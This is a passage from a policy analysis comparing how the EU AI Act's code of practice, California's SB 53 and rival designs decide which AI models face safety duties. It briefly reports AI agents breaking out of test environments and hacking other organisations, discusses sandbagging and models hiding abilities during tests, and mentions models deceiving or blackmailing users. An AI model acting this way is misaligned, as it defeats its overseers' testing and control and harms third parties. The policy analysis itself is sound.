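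The company then decides which entries are systemic, and it has most of its discretion at this step. A risk has to meet all three parts of the Act's definition, and the requirement that it be specific to high-impact capabilities can exclude many risks. For example, a model might mark down job applicants by race. Discrimination is among the examples, so the company has to consider it, and the bias could spread through every recruitment product built on the model. But much weaker models can show the same bias, so the company could argue that the risk doesn't depend on advanced capabilities and drop it.

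Damage to the mental health of people who grow attached to a chatbot is harder to classify. Simple chatbots can cause it too, but a more capable model may hold longer and more persuasive conversations. Two conscientious companies could disagree about whether it counts as a systemic risk without either clearly breaking the code. A company that decides it does count must develop scenarios for how the harm might happen, analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, as it would for biological weapons.

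The process does not guarantee that a company will find any risk beyond the four specified ones, but the company must describe to the AI Office how it searched. In cases of doubt, the code calls for a good-faith reading of the appendix. The chairs favoured a narrow interpretation and asked the Commission in their statement to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". If the Commission agreed, the open list would in practice be much shorter than its examples suggest.

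### From analysis to the model report

Suppose a signatory has trained a model that is much better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software. To analyse the cyber risk, the company gathers general evidence, such as incident records and interviews with experts, and then tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. These might include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, or a human uplift study, which measures how much better people perform a task with the model's help. The company also traces how an attack might unfold and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or a word such as "moderate".

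A signatory that uses no independent evaluators must explain how it met the conditions for going without them. After a model's release, signatories must normally give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to give this access if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed as safe.

The company decides whether to go ahead using "systemic risk tiers" defined in its framework. For cyber offence, one tier might be a model that finds common flaws when an expert directs it, and the next a model that breaks into a well-defended network unaided. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must exceed the model's current abilities. The company must use tiers for the four specified risks, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them. It must also leave a safety margin,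 since tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards.

If the company doesn't find the risk acceptable, it has promised not to proceed with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. That could mean delaying a launch or recalling a model already on sale. The promise resembles SB 1047's ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, except that the company writes its own criteria and must explain to the AI Office how they keep the risk acceptable. Under the code, the lax company in the California example would have to defend its expert-virologist threshold even though the CBRN entry expressly mentions lowering the barriers for malicious actors.

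Safety mitigations include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse some requests and limiting access to vetted users. They have to withstand deliberate attempts to remove or evade them. The code also requires the company to protect the model's parameters from theft. At a minimum, the company must plan for insiders and for outside groups that have roughly the skill of ten experienced professionals, several months to work and a budget of up to €1 million. This security commitment ends when the company publishes the parameters, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

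The company justifies its decision to proceed in a Model Report, which it should give the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The report also states the conditions under which that justification would fail and includes the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim version and the office thinks it is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

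The public sees less of signatories' frameworks and reports than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks in every case. The remaining commitments cover internal responsibilities, record-keeping and serious incidents, which signatories must report by deadlines that depend on the harm.

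### Who signed, and what binds the rest

The European Commission lists 21 full signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with models in the top tier. xAI signed that chapter but not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign any of the code, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek haven't signed either, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

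A company that doesn't sign the code of practice is still bound by the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it has to demonstrate compliance through other means. It also gives up the legal certainty that signatories receive, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It hasn't committed to the code's tiers or report format, so it would have to persuade the AI Office that its own method meets Article 55.

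In practice, the code may still be the standard for companies that don't sign it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way".

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, 3 per cent is $600 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Commission's strongest measure is to take a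 model off the market. In September a spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

So far the Commission has only requested information, which is the mildest of these powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments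 and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. On 6 December the Commission's public position was still that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

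The Act may not apply to either incident, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as failures of risk assessment. The code covers development as well as release, and both companies have signed it. But a voluntary code probably can't extend the Act to conduct that the Act exempts, so the outcome will depend largely on how broadly the exemption applies.

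The Commission also has difficulty checking what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit alone. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify figures for training compute and evaluation results.

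Parliament and the member states have amended the AI Act once, through the Digital Omnibus package, which doesn't appear to have changed the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission's copy of Article 51, which marks amendments, shows none. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says the changes mostly concern other parts of the Act. The package postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content showing people without their consent.

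### The EU's open list and California's closed one

The EU's presumption covers a general model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, but SB 53 does not. Above 10^26 operations, both laws apply. California's list of hazards is closed, so a developer knows in advance which ones it must assess. An EU provider has to identify some of the hazards itself, and the AI Office may later disagree with its conclusions.

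The EU code covers mass political manipulation, but California's SB 53 does not. A signatory to the EU code must test whether its model can hold deceptive, individually tailored conversations with millions of voters before an election, define risk tiers for that ability, and withhold the model if the risk is unacceptable. Under SB 53 the same ability isn't a catastrophic risk, because manipulation is not one of the three listed kinds of conduct and a distorted election need not kill anyone or damage property. A developer could leave it out of its California framework and still comply.

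## The case for covering only the largest general models

The defenders of two-stage rules include legal scholars, the California legislators who passed SB 53, a free-market think tank and at least one company that the law regulates. They disagree about details, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. General models trained with more compute are usually more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. (Empirical.)
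2. The largest general models sometimes gain abilities that their developers did not plan or predict. (Empirical.)
3. A developer can work out training compute cheaply before training ends, and outsiders can check the figure. Neither is true of dangerous abilities. (Empirical.)
4. Few models below the compute threshold could cause a listed catastrophe. (Empirical.)
5. Only a few rich companies train models above the threshold. (Empirical.)
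6. Nearly everyone wants to prevent the listed catastrophes. (Empirical.)
7. Governments should place expensive duties where danger is most likely and the cost is easiest to bear. (A value judgement.)

The conclusion is that a law should start with the largest general models, require their developers to look for the listed hazards, and base the required safeguards on what they find. Six of the seven premises are empirical, and some could become false while the statute stays the same.

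### What a developer can know before training ends

A developer needs to know before training begins whether the law requires it to guard a model's parameters, because a thief can steal them during the run. Heim and Koessler point out that companies already calculate compute in advance, because they have to budget for tens of thousands of chips. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by the working group that Newsom convened after his veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the term "determination time" for the point when a developer can tell whether a model meets a threshold. They note that a developer can hardly follow rules about training data if it learns only after release that the rules apply.

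Tests of a model's abilities come too late for this purpose, and Heim and Koessler see other problems with using them as the first stage. Small changes in how a question is worded can change the result. Proving that a model lacks an ability is harder than proving that it has one. A company could also make a model do badly on the test, or a deceptive model could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. By contrast, a developer that cuts its training compute to stay under a threshold usually gets a worse model, at least until methods improve.

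The claim that outsiders can check the compute figure is weaker. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could confirm a customer's total, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests. But a developer that runs its own data centres has no such bill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all the jurisdictions it compares rely on self-reported figures and none has an independent technical check. Bommasani and colleagues see an advantage in ability tests here, because outsiders can repeat them, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's machines. Compute is easy to calculate, but it is hard to dispute mainly because few outsiders have the necessary records.

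### Abilities that nobody planned

Unlike a chess program, which can surprise its developers only at chess, a general model learns from text about almost everything, including chemistry and computer security. Its developers have to test it to find out what it can do.

*The role of compute thresholds* gives an example from the development of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The smaller versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication. At about 2 × 10^22 operations the scores jumped well above chance, and they kept rising with scale. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, because a test that gives credit only for fully correct answers can make steady progress look sudden. According to the article, though, an all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. That seems right for the listed hazards, because a cyberattack that almost gets into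 a network does no damage.

If surprises come with scale, new dangers should appear first in the largest models. Smaller developers would reach the same abilities later, as methods improve, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that researchers could use the interval to study the danger and prepare defences. California's legislature describes much the same purpose in finding (k) of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It says it needs to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems, "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

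This early-warning argument is harder to refute than the claim that small models are safe, because it can hold even if some models below the threshold are dangerous, provided a larger model showed the same danger first. It doesn't work for a danger that never appears in a large general model, as might happen with specialised biology models.

### A few companies and a short list

Finding (k) is also about cost. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold keeps the burden low because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated the price of the chips for a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments, which is too much for a university laboratory to cross that threshold by accident.

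Supporters of the California bills emphasized the bills' narrow scope. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that a developer below the bill's $100 million threshold would have had almost no duties. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, says that SB 53 would apply only to a small number of well-resourced companies.

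Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, arguing that it would formalise what Anthropic and many other leading developers already did voluntarily. This is fair evidence that large companies can afford to comply. But Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because SB 53 would bind its rivals too. It argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

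However, the number of covered models is likely to grow. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which would reduce their $70 million figure to under $20 million by late 2028. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. Only a handful were thought to be above 10^26, but the projection for 2030 is 239.

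SB 53's revenue test would still spare smaller companies the heavier duties. The legislature chose that test even though Newsom's working group had advised against generic thresholds based on company size (Bommasani and colleagues). The group warned that small companies can build influential and possibly risky models.

The short list of hazards also limits a company's work, since it doesn't have to decide, for example, which political messages are harmful. For incident reports, Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with "a tightly defined set of harms" and widening it after periodic review. They warn that reporting systems in other fields have sometimes collected so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find.

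Legislators have shown unusual agreement about these hazards. The Illinois House passed its law by 110 votes to none, and the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. But people who agree that a man-made epidemic would be terrible can disagree about whether AI makes one likely, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about the probabilities.

Agreement about the list also doesn't show that other harms matter less. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would address biased hiring through rules on how people use AI, and privacy and copyright through rules for every general model. Tort and criminal law would apply whatever a model's size. The case for a narrow law is therefore much stronger where legislators have also passed rules for these other harms.

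### A cheap filter before an expensive test

Critics can object that the two stages measure different things, since the scope test counts arithmetic operations and the hazard test concerns deaths and property damage. A model can involve a great many operations without threatening to cause either kind of harm.

Heim and Koessler largely accept this. They argue that more compute lowers a model's "loss", the error in its predictions, that lower loss usually brings more ability, and that more ability usually brings more risk. Since none of these links is exact, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They think crossing a compute threshold can justify fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, but more burdensome safeguards should depend on the test results. A developer might have to guard a model closely from the start, but should be able to relax those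 safeguards once the tests show little danger.

Compute thresholds act as a first filter, and their defenders say that regulators routinely use such filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it studies the ecological risk in depth. EU data protection law requires impact assessments from organisations that process personal data on a large scale. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Reserve, which supervises banks more closely once they hold $250 billion in assets.

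The comparisons show that filtering before testing is normal, but not that compute is a good filter. A contaminant's concentration directly measures what does the damage, and a bank's size roughly limits how much its collapse can hurt everyone else. A model's size doesn't limit the harm it can contribute to, because a biological weapon is just as deadly if a small model helped to make it.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them above the threshold, and a full set of hazard tests costs $1 million per model. Testing every model would cost $1 billion, while testing only those 20 would cost $20 million. How well the threshold works as a filter depends mostly on how many dangerous models it misses.

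The defenders' reply holds if ten models are dangerous and nine of them are above the threshold. Testing only the models above the threshold would find nine for 2 per cent of the cost of testing every model. Finding the tenth would cost another $980 million. Assuming the tests would prevent the harm, that is worth spending only if the tenth model would almost certainly cause $1 billion in damage, the level at which SB 53 starts to count property damage as catastrophic, or would have a fair chance of causing much more.

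If five of the ten dangerous models were below the threshold, spending the same $980 million on tests would find five models instead of one. The tests would pay for themselves if each of the five had about a 20 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, or a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 billion. The reply then fails, at least as a defence of relying on compute alone. Lawmakers could still avoid testing every model by adding a second filter, such as the EU's power to designate a smaller model whose capabilities match those of the largest.

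Nobody knows the actual proportions, and they may be changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that can fail, because developers now gain more from later training and from the computation a model uses while answering. SB 53 doesn't count the latter. Ansari considers training compute a useful early screen that leaves everything after training ungoverned. *Small models, big threats* (2026) proposes judging models by their demonstrated capabilities, but acknowledges that this requires a skilled regulator with enough resources to keep its tests up to date.

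Heim and Koessler's argument fits the EU Act better than SB 53. Under the EU Act, a provider can show that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can extend the rules to a dangerous model below it. SB 53 allows neither. The lack of an exemption for harmless models matters little, because their developers mostly just have to publish documents about them. The lack of a way to add smaller models is more serious, because the state can't require anything of a small model's developer under SB 53, even when it knows the model is dangerous.

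### Trust but verify

California's legislature conceded in finding (n) that a later law may have to cover general models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier, though it didn't mention specialised models.

The reasoning behind this approach comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who call it "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their own models, so the state lets them design their own precautions. Because their accounts may be incomplete, outsiders need ways to check them, including published information, independent evaluators, protected whistleblowers and incident reports. The working group expected disclosure to be fairly cheap, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

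*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment by a team that includes several of the same people, describes an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Requiring companies to produce evidence is meant to ease this problem by informing later laws. thezvi adds the political argument that legislators should act early because laws passed after a disaster tend to be worse.

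SB 53 so far relies more on trust than on verification, because legislators removed the independent audits before passing it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and say that California still has to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favours disclosure over advance approval, but warns that regular filings could become a formality if the state doesn't analyse them.

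The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes the act's main means of correction, a yearly review of its definitions. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) present the review as the law's response to more efficient training, which could put riskier models below the threshold. According to Reason Foundation, efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train when the act came into force in January 2026 would take about 6 × 10^25 by the first review a year later.

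The department will see much more evidence about large models than about small ones, because only developers above the threshold have to file reports. If large models keep proving harmless, the filings will be evidence that the threshold is too low. If small models become dangerous, the department will have to learn this from outside researchers, voluntary reports or an accident.

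## The cases for drawing the line by hazard, by developer or by use

Some critics of the two-stage rule would instead cover dangerous models of any size. Others would cover any company that spends heavily on AI, whatever it builds. A third group would leave models and their developers alone and punish people who use models to do harm. These groups disagree with one another about as much as with the rule's defenders, but Governor Newsom used arguments from two of them when he vetoed SB 1047.

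### Cover dangerous models of any size

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described two options, regulating models by their cost and computation or judging "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He wrote that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He gave no example of such a model and did not explain how the state would find one.

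In the same message, Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is an argument for regulating uses, which can lead to a different result from regulating hazards. A law based on hazard would cover a small virology model as soon as it existed, while a law based on use would not apply until somebody did something with it. Newsom still agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

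A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and does even less about specialised models. Its duties are much lighter, though, so he may have objected less to the threshold than to attaching strict duties to it.

Two months before the veto, Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the model developer Cohere, made the technical case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that researchers can predict how much more compute will reduce a model's average error, but not which abilities will appear at a given scale. The published "scaling laws" are often based on fewer than a hundred models. Legislators therefore had no scientific basis for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number, and no model in use at the time met the American threshold.

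Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on enough text can still use a lot of compute.

Hooker would combine hazard tests with other measures in an index, rank each year's models on it, and audit the top 5 to 10 per cent. The hazard tests would cover whatever worries the government most, such as help with biological weapons. Officials could rank specialised models separately, comparing biology models with each other rather than with chat assistants. The line would move automatically, like the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of the median income. If developers released 1,000 models in a year, somebody would have to score them all, and auditors would then examine 50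 to 100, whether none of the models was dangerous or 200 were. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers, makes similar recommendations.

Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and keep the definition up to date. Legislators would then at least not have to guess which numerical thresholds will make sense in five years.

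There are precedents for applying a hazard test regardless of size. Bommasani and colleagues mention the American limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. They recommend choosing a threshold that fits the aim of the law, and think one based on test results may be right if the aim is to prevent misuse of particular abilities. But lead is easier to measure than a model's abilities. A laboratory can test a toy with a standard method, and the manufacturer can't easily hide the lead, whereas a developer could train a model to hide its abilities during testing.

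Defenders of the two-stage rule reply that a developer couldn't know whether such a law covered it until it had run the expensive tests, so they want a cheap filter first. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, also argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. Governments and the public still learn most of what they know about these dangers from the large developers, so this could leave everyone worse informed. Bommasani and colleagues raise a related problem with an earlier New York rule on AI. When companies decide for themselves whether a law applies to them, the result can be widespread "null compliance", in which hardly anyone files anything and officials can't tell the evaders from the exempt companies.

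Both objections are strongest against a law that makes every developer test its own models. They are weaker if a government laboratory chooses which models to test, or if duties begin only when somebody has found a danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan would cautiously consider imposing duties this way on models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler call the argument over whether capability or compute thresholds are better "misguided", because they see the two as complements and think capability thresholds might become more important. Timing remains a problem, because if the government finds the danger only after the developer has published the weights, nobody can take back the copies.

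### Cover companies that spend enough

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. In their sample wording, a law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on computation. Ball wrote his part before joining the White House science office.

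Part of the case for drawing the line by developer is that SB 1047's compute threshold would already have missed capable models when Newsom vetoed the bill. Around that time, OpenAI released its first o1 models, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. The small version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A test based on OpenAI's spending would have covered it, because the company's obligations would not depend on the size of any one model.

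They also argue that training compute is getting harder to define. They ask whether lost work counts twice when a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, and whether all customer use counts as training if the model keeps learning during that use. A covered model might also discover a much more efficient design, which the developer could use to train a powerful successor below the threshold. Should the law cover the successor because of its design's origin? Legislators could answer each of these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to structure their training around the answers.

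The more important argument concerns dangers that don't belong to any single model:

- A company might guard its algorithms so badly that a foreign government steals them and builds its own powerful models.
- An employee might sabotage the systems that a company relies on for safety.
- Hundreds of small models working together might do what one large model can do, although each is below the threshold.
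- A company might own a capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a weaker model that does, and somebody might combine them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because mismanagement can make its products dangerous overnight, whereas they usually approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's products, since its safety depends on how well the company keeps monitoring it for new attacks. Supervising the company also avoids arguments about when a changed model counts as a new one. The company could report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in everything it is training, storing or selling.

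The obvious way to avoid such a law is to split a company into several smaller ones. Courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and such a split would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

The financial tiers in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly follow this approach, but both texts still start from the size of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such mixtures a sensible intermediate step. A proposal in Lawfare, a legal publication, would go further by making every frontier developer a member of a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would have the force of law. Members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The executive branch was considering such a body in 2026. Congress would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

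Defenders of other designs reply that spending tests miss small companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede this. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, they write, "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate them. They suggest a second set of company rules if only a manageable number of companies build such models, but doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on owning or using powerful models might then become necessary, but these would seriously restrict personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. In any case, Ball and Ramakrishnan would spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

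A spending test also works poorly for models already in circulation. A company might spend $2 billion one year, publish a model's weights and then go bankrupt. The law would usefully have covered the company while it trained and tested the model, but there would be no company left to supervise while other people ran the copies.

### Regulate uses, or rely on general law

Opponents of SB 1047 most often argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate its development. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, compared a model to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so nobody can tell from the motor whether the product is safe. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) wrote that if the law held motor makers responsible for every misuse, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He supported some regulation.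 The *Andrew Ng Statement* to the US Senate asks for safe medical devices, safe self-driving cars and underwriting software that doesn't discriminate.

In an August 2024 letter to Senator Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons or weapons of mass destruction, or to carry out large cyberattacks. It argued that a bill aimed at AI technology "rather than penalizing bad conduct" would therefore add little protection and a lot of cost. Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) complained that the bill did nothing about "potential misbehavior by end users", and dismissed the catastrophes the bill listed as "speculative fiction".

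a16z had investments in nearly a hundred AI companies, and some of its letter overstated the bill's reach. It claimed that even young companies routinely exceeded the $100 million cost threshold, but its evidence was that some had raised more than that from investors. The threshold applied to the cost of training one model. The point about existing criminal law doesn't depend on any of this, however, and Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, restated it for a16z after the veto. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, he writes, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't set up special rules for making hammers. Congress likewise encouraged the growth of the internet without regulating the protocols it runs on. Perault would spend public money on training prosecutors to handle cases that involve AI.

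By 2026 a16z had kept the principle but accepted some rules for models. In a January podcast, *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, Perault, Ramaswamy and Casado (2026) again argued for applying existing criminal, civil rights and consumer law to people and companies that use AI. But a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which the podcast promotes, also suggests that a federal office could test whether models can help with CBRN attacks or evade human control. It adds that developers of the more powerful base models could publish a short list of facts, including the release date, intended uses, languages and licence terms. This list is close to the basic report that SB 53 requires from every frontier developer, but the roadmap doesn't suggest that developers publish safety frameworks. If legislators insist on a threshold, a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based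 Thresholds* recommends basing it on revenue rather than compute.

A law covering every important use of AI can be more burdensome than one covering a dozen developers, because it reaches far more businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies that used AI in decisions affecting access to jobs, housing, banking and similar things. It defined decisions so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Relying on general law is much cheaper, since most companies already have to obey it.

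The defenders' main reply is that catastrophic misuse has no regulated deployer, meaning a business that puts the model to use and answers for the result. A bank that refuses loans with an AI system has a licence, an address and customers who can complain, but a terrorist group that downloads a model has none of these and is unlikely to follow rules such as a duty to write an impact assessment. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi objects that a government that lets developers build dangerous systems and then restricts their use has no way to enforce the restrictions on users, "let alone on the systems themselves". The inability to enforce restrictions on the systems matters for loss of control. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that regulating the person using a model makes little sense if the model deceives or blackmails that person.

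Criminal law allows police to arrest people who are still preparing an attack, and governments can control other things an attacker needs, such as pathogens and laboratory supplies. But the threat of punishment does little to deter people who expect to die or remain anonymous, and punishing an attacker would not undo an epidemic.

The motor comparison is also less convincing for the listed catastrophes than for ordinary products. An attacker can buy a motor anywhere, but may not be able to find someone who knows how to grow a dangerous virus. If a model supplies that knowledge, its developer has contributed the part that is hard to get. SB 1047's exclusion for publicly available information was meant to draw this distinction.

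Ng's better argument, in the same letter, is that nobody knows how to build a model that people can't adapt to harmful purposes. Users have repeatedly got past the safeguards on closed models and removed them from open ones. The final SB 1047 required reasonable care, not a guarantee, so a developer could have complied without solving this problem. But if determined users can always remove the safeguards, withholding the model is the only precaution that works against them.

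### A small firm with a dangerous model

Suppose a firm with 30 employees trains a model to answer questions about laboratory work on viruses. The firm trains the 10-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly one eight-hundredth of the American threshold. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, the chips for the run would cost about $84,000. The firm hopes to sell support to vaccine companies and publishes the weights to attract customers. Nobody there has noticed that the model can also guide a beginner through making a virus spread more easily.

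| Design | Would it catch the model? | When? | Cost to harmless developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-stage rule** | No, in the American laws. In the EU, only if the model is general and the Commission designates it. | After someone alerts the Commission, if at all | None for small developers |
| **Hazard at any size** | Yes, if the tests are good enough | Before release, if every developer has to test | Testing costs for every developer |
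| **Spending by the developer** | No | Only if the firm grows enormously or a covered company takes over the model | None for small developers |
| **Use, or general law** | It would catch an attacker, not the model | During preparations at the earliest, and possibly after an attack | Low under general law; much higher under detailed rules for users |

Only the hazard test could stop the release, and its cost depends on how the law organises testing. In the earlier example of 1,000 new models a year, full tests cost $1 billion for all of them and $20 million for the 20 largest. If officials first gave each model a $10,000 screening test of virology and hacking questions, and 30 models scored high enough to need full tests, the total would be $40 million. If the virology model were the only dangerous one, the developers of the other 29 would have gone through full tests unnecessarily, and some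 would be small firms that a $1 million bill could put out of business. The government could pay instead, which would protect the firms but not reduce the total.

The screening test might also fail, because the firm's model could score badly if the questions were wrong or if it needs a particular style of prompt. The hazard test would then work no better than the others and would have cost much more.

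If a company that spends $5 billion a year on AI released the same model, a spending test would now cover the developer, and its supervisor could ask about virology capabilities in any model the company owns. SB 53 still wouldn't require an assessment of this model, even if the company were a large frontier developer, because the model is too small and too specialised. The ability to reach such models is the clearest advantage of regulating companies rather than models.

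Under general law, victims could also sue the firm itself for negligence if someone used the model to start an epidemic, and the threat of a lawsuit might persuade a careful firm to test before release. But a firm of 30 people with a few million dollars can't pay for a billion dollars of damage. Unless the law made the firm insure against it, most of the loss would fall on the victims.

### The factual questions in dispute

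Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much liberty or competition to give up for safety. Much of it, though, depends on facts that people could in principle find out:

- **How many dangerous models are below the compute threshold?** If a large general model always shows a danger first, and smaller ones follow years later, the two-stage rule gives governments time to prepare. If small models follow within weeks, or show dangers that large ones never do, the case for a hazard test at any size is much stronger.
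- **Can a cheap test find them?** A screening test for $10,000 that missed few dangerous models would answer most of the objection about cost. If reliable answers take months of work by expert virologists, only a few models a year can get them.
- **Will dangerous development stay with a few rich companies?** Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten at the frontier in the United States. A spending test works as long as the serious dangers come from companies like these.
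- **How much of the danger comes from a company's conduct?** Theft, sabotage and unsafe internal use may matter more than the abilities of any one released model. If so, a law that looks at models one by one will miss much of the problem even when it covers the right models.
- **How much does a model add to what an attacker could do without it, and can its developer prevent the misuse?** If the model adds little beyond textbooks and search engines, there is not much for a special law to prevent. If it adds a lot but users can easily remove its safeguards, governments have to choose between restricting its release and strengthening their defences. The case for duties on developers is best where the model adds a lot and the safeguards hold.

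## Does training compute still pick out the dangerous models?

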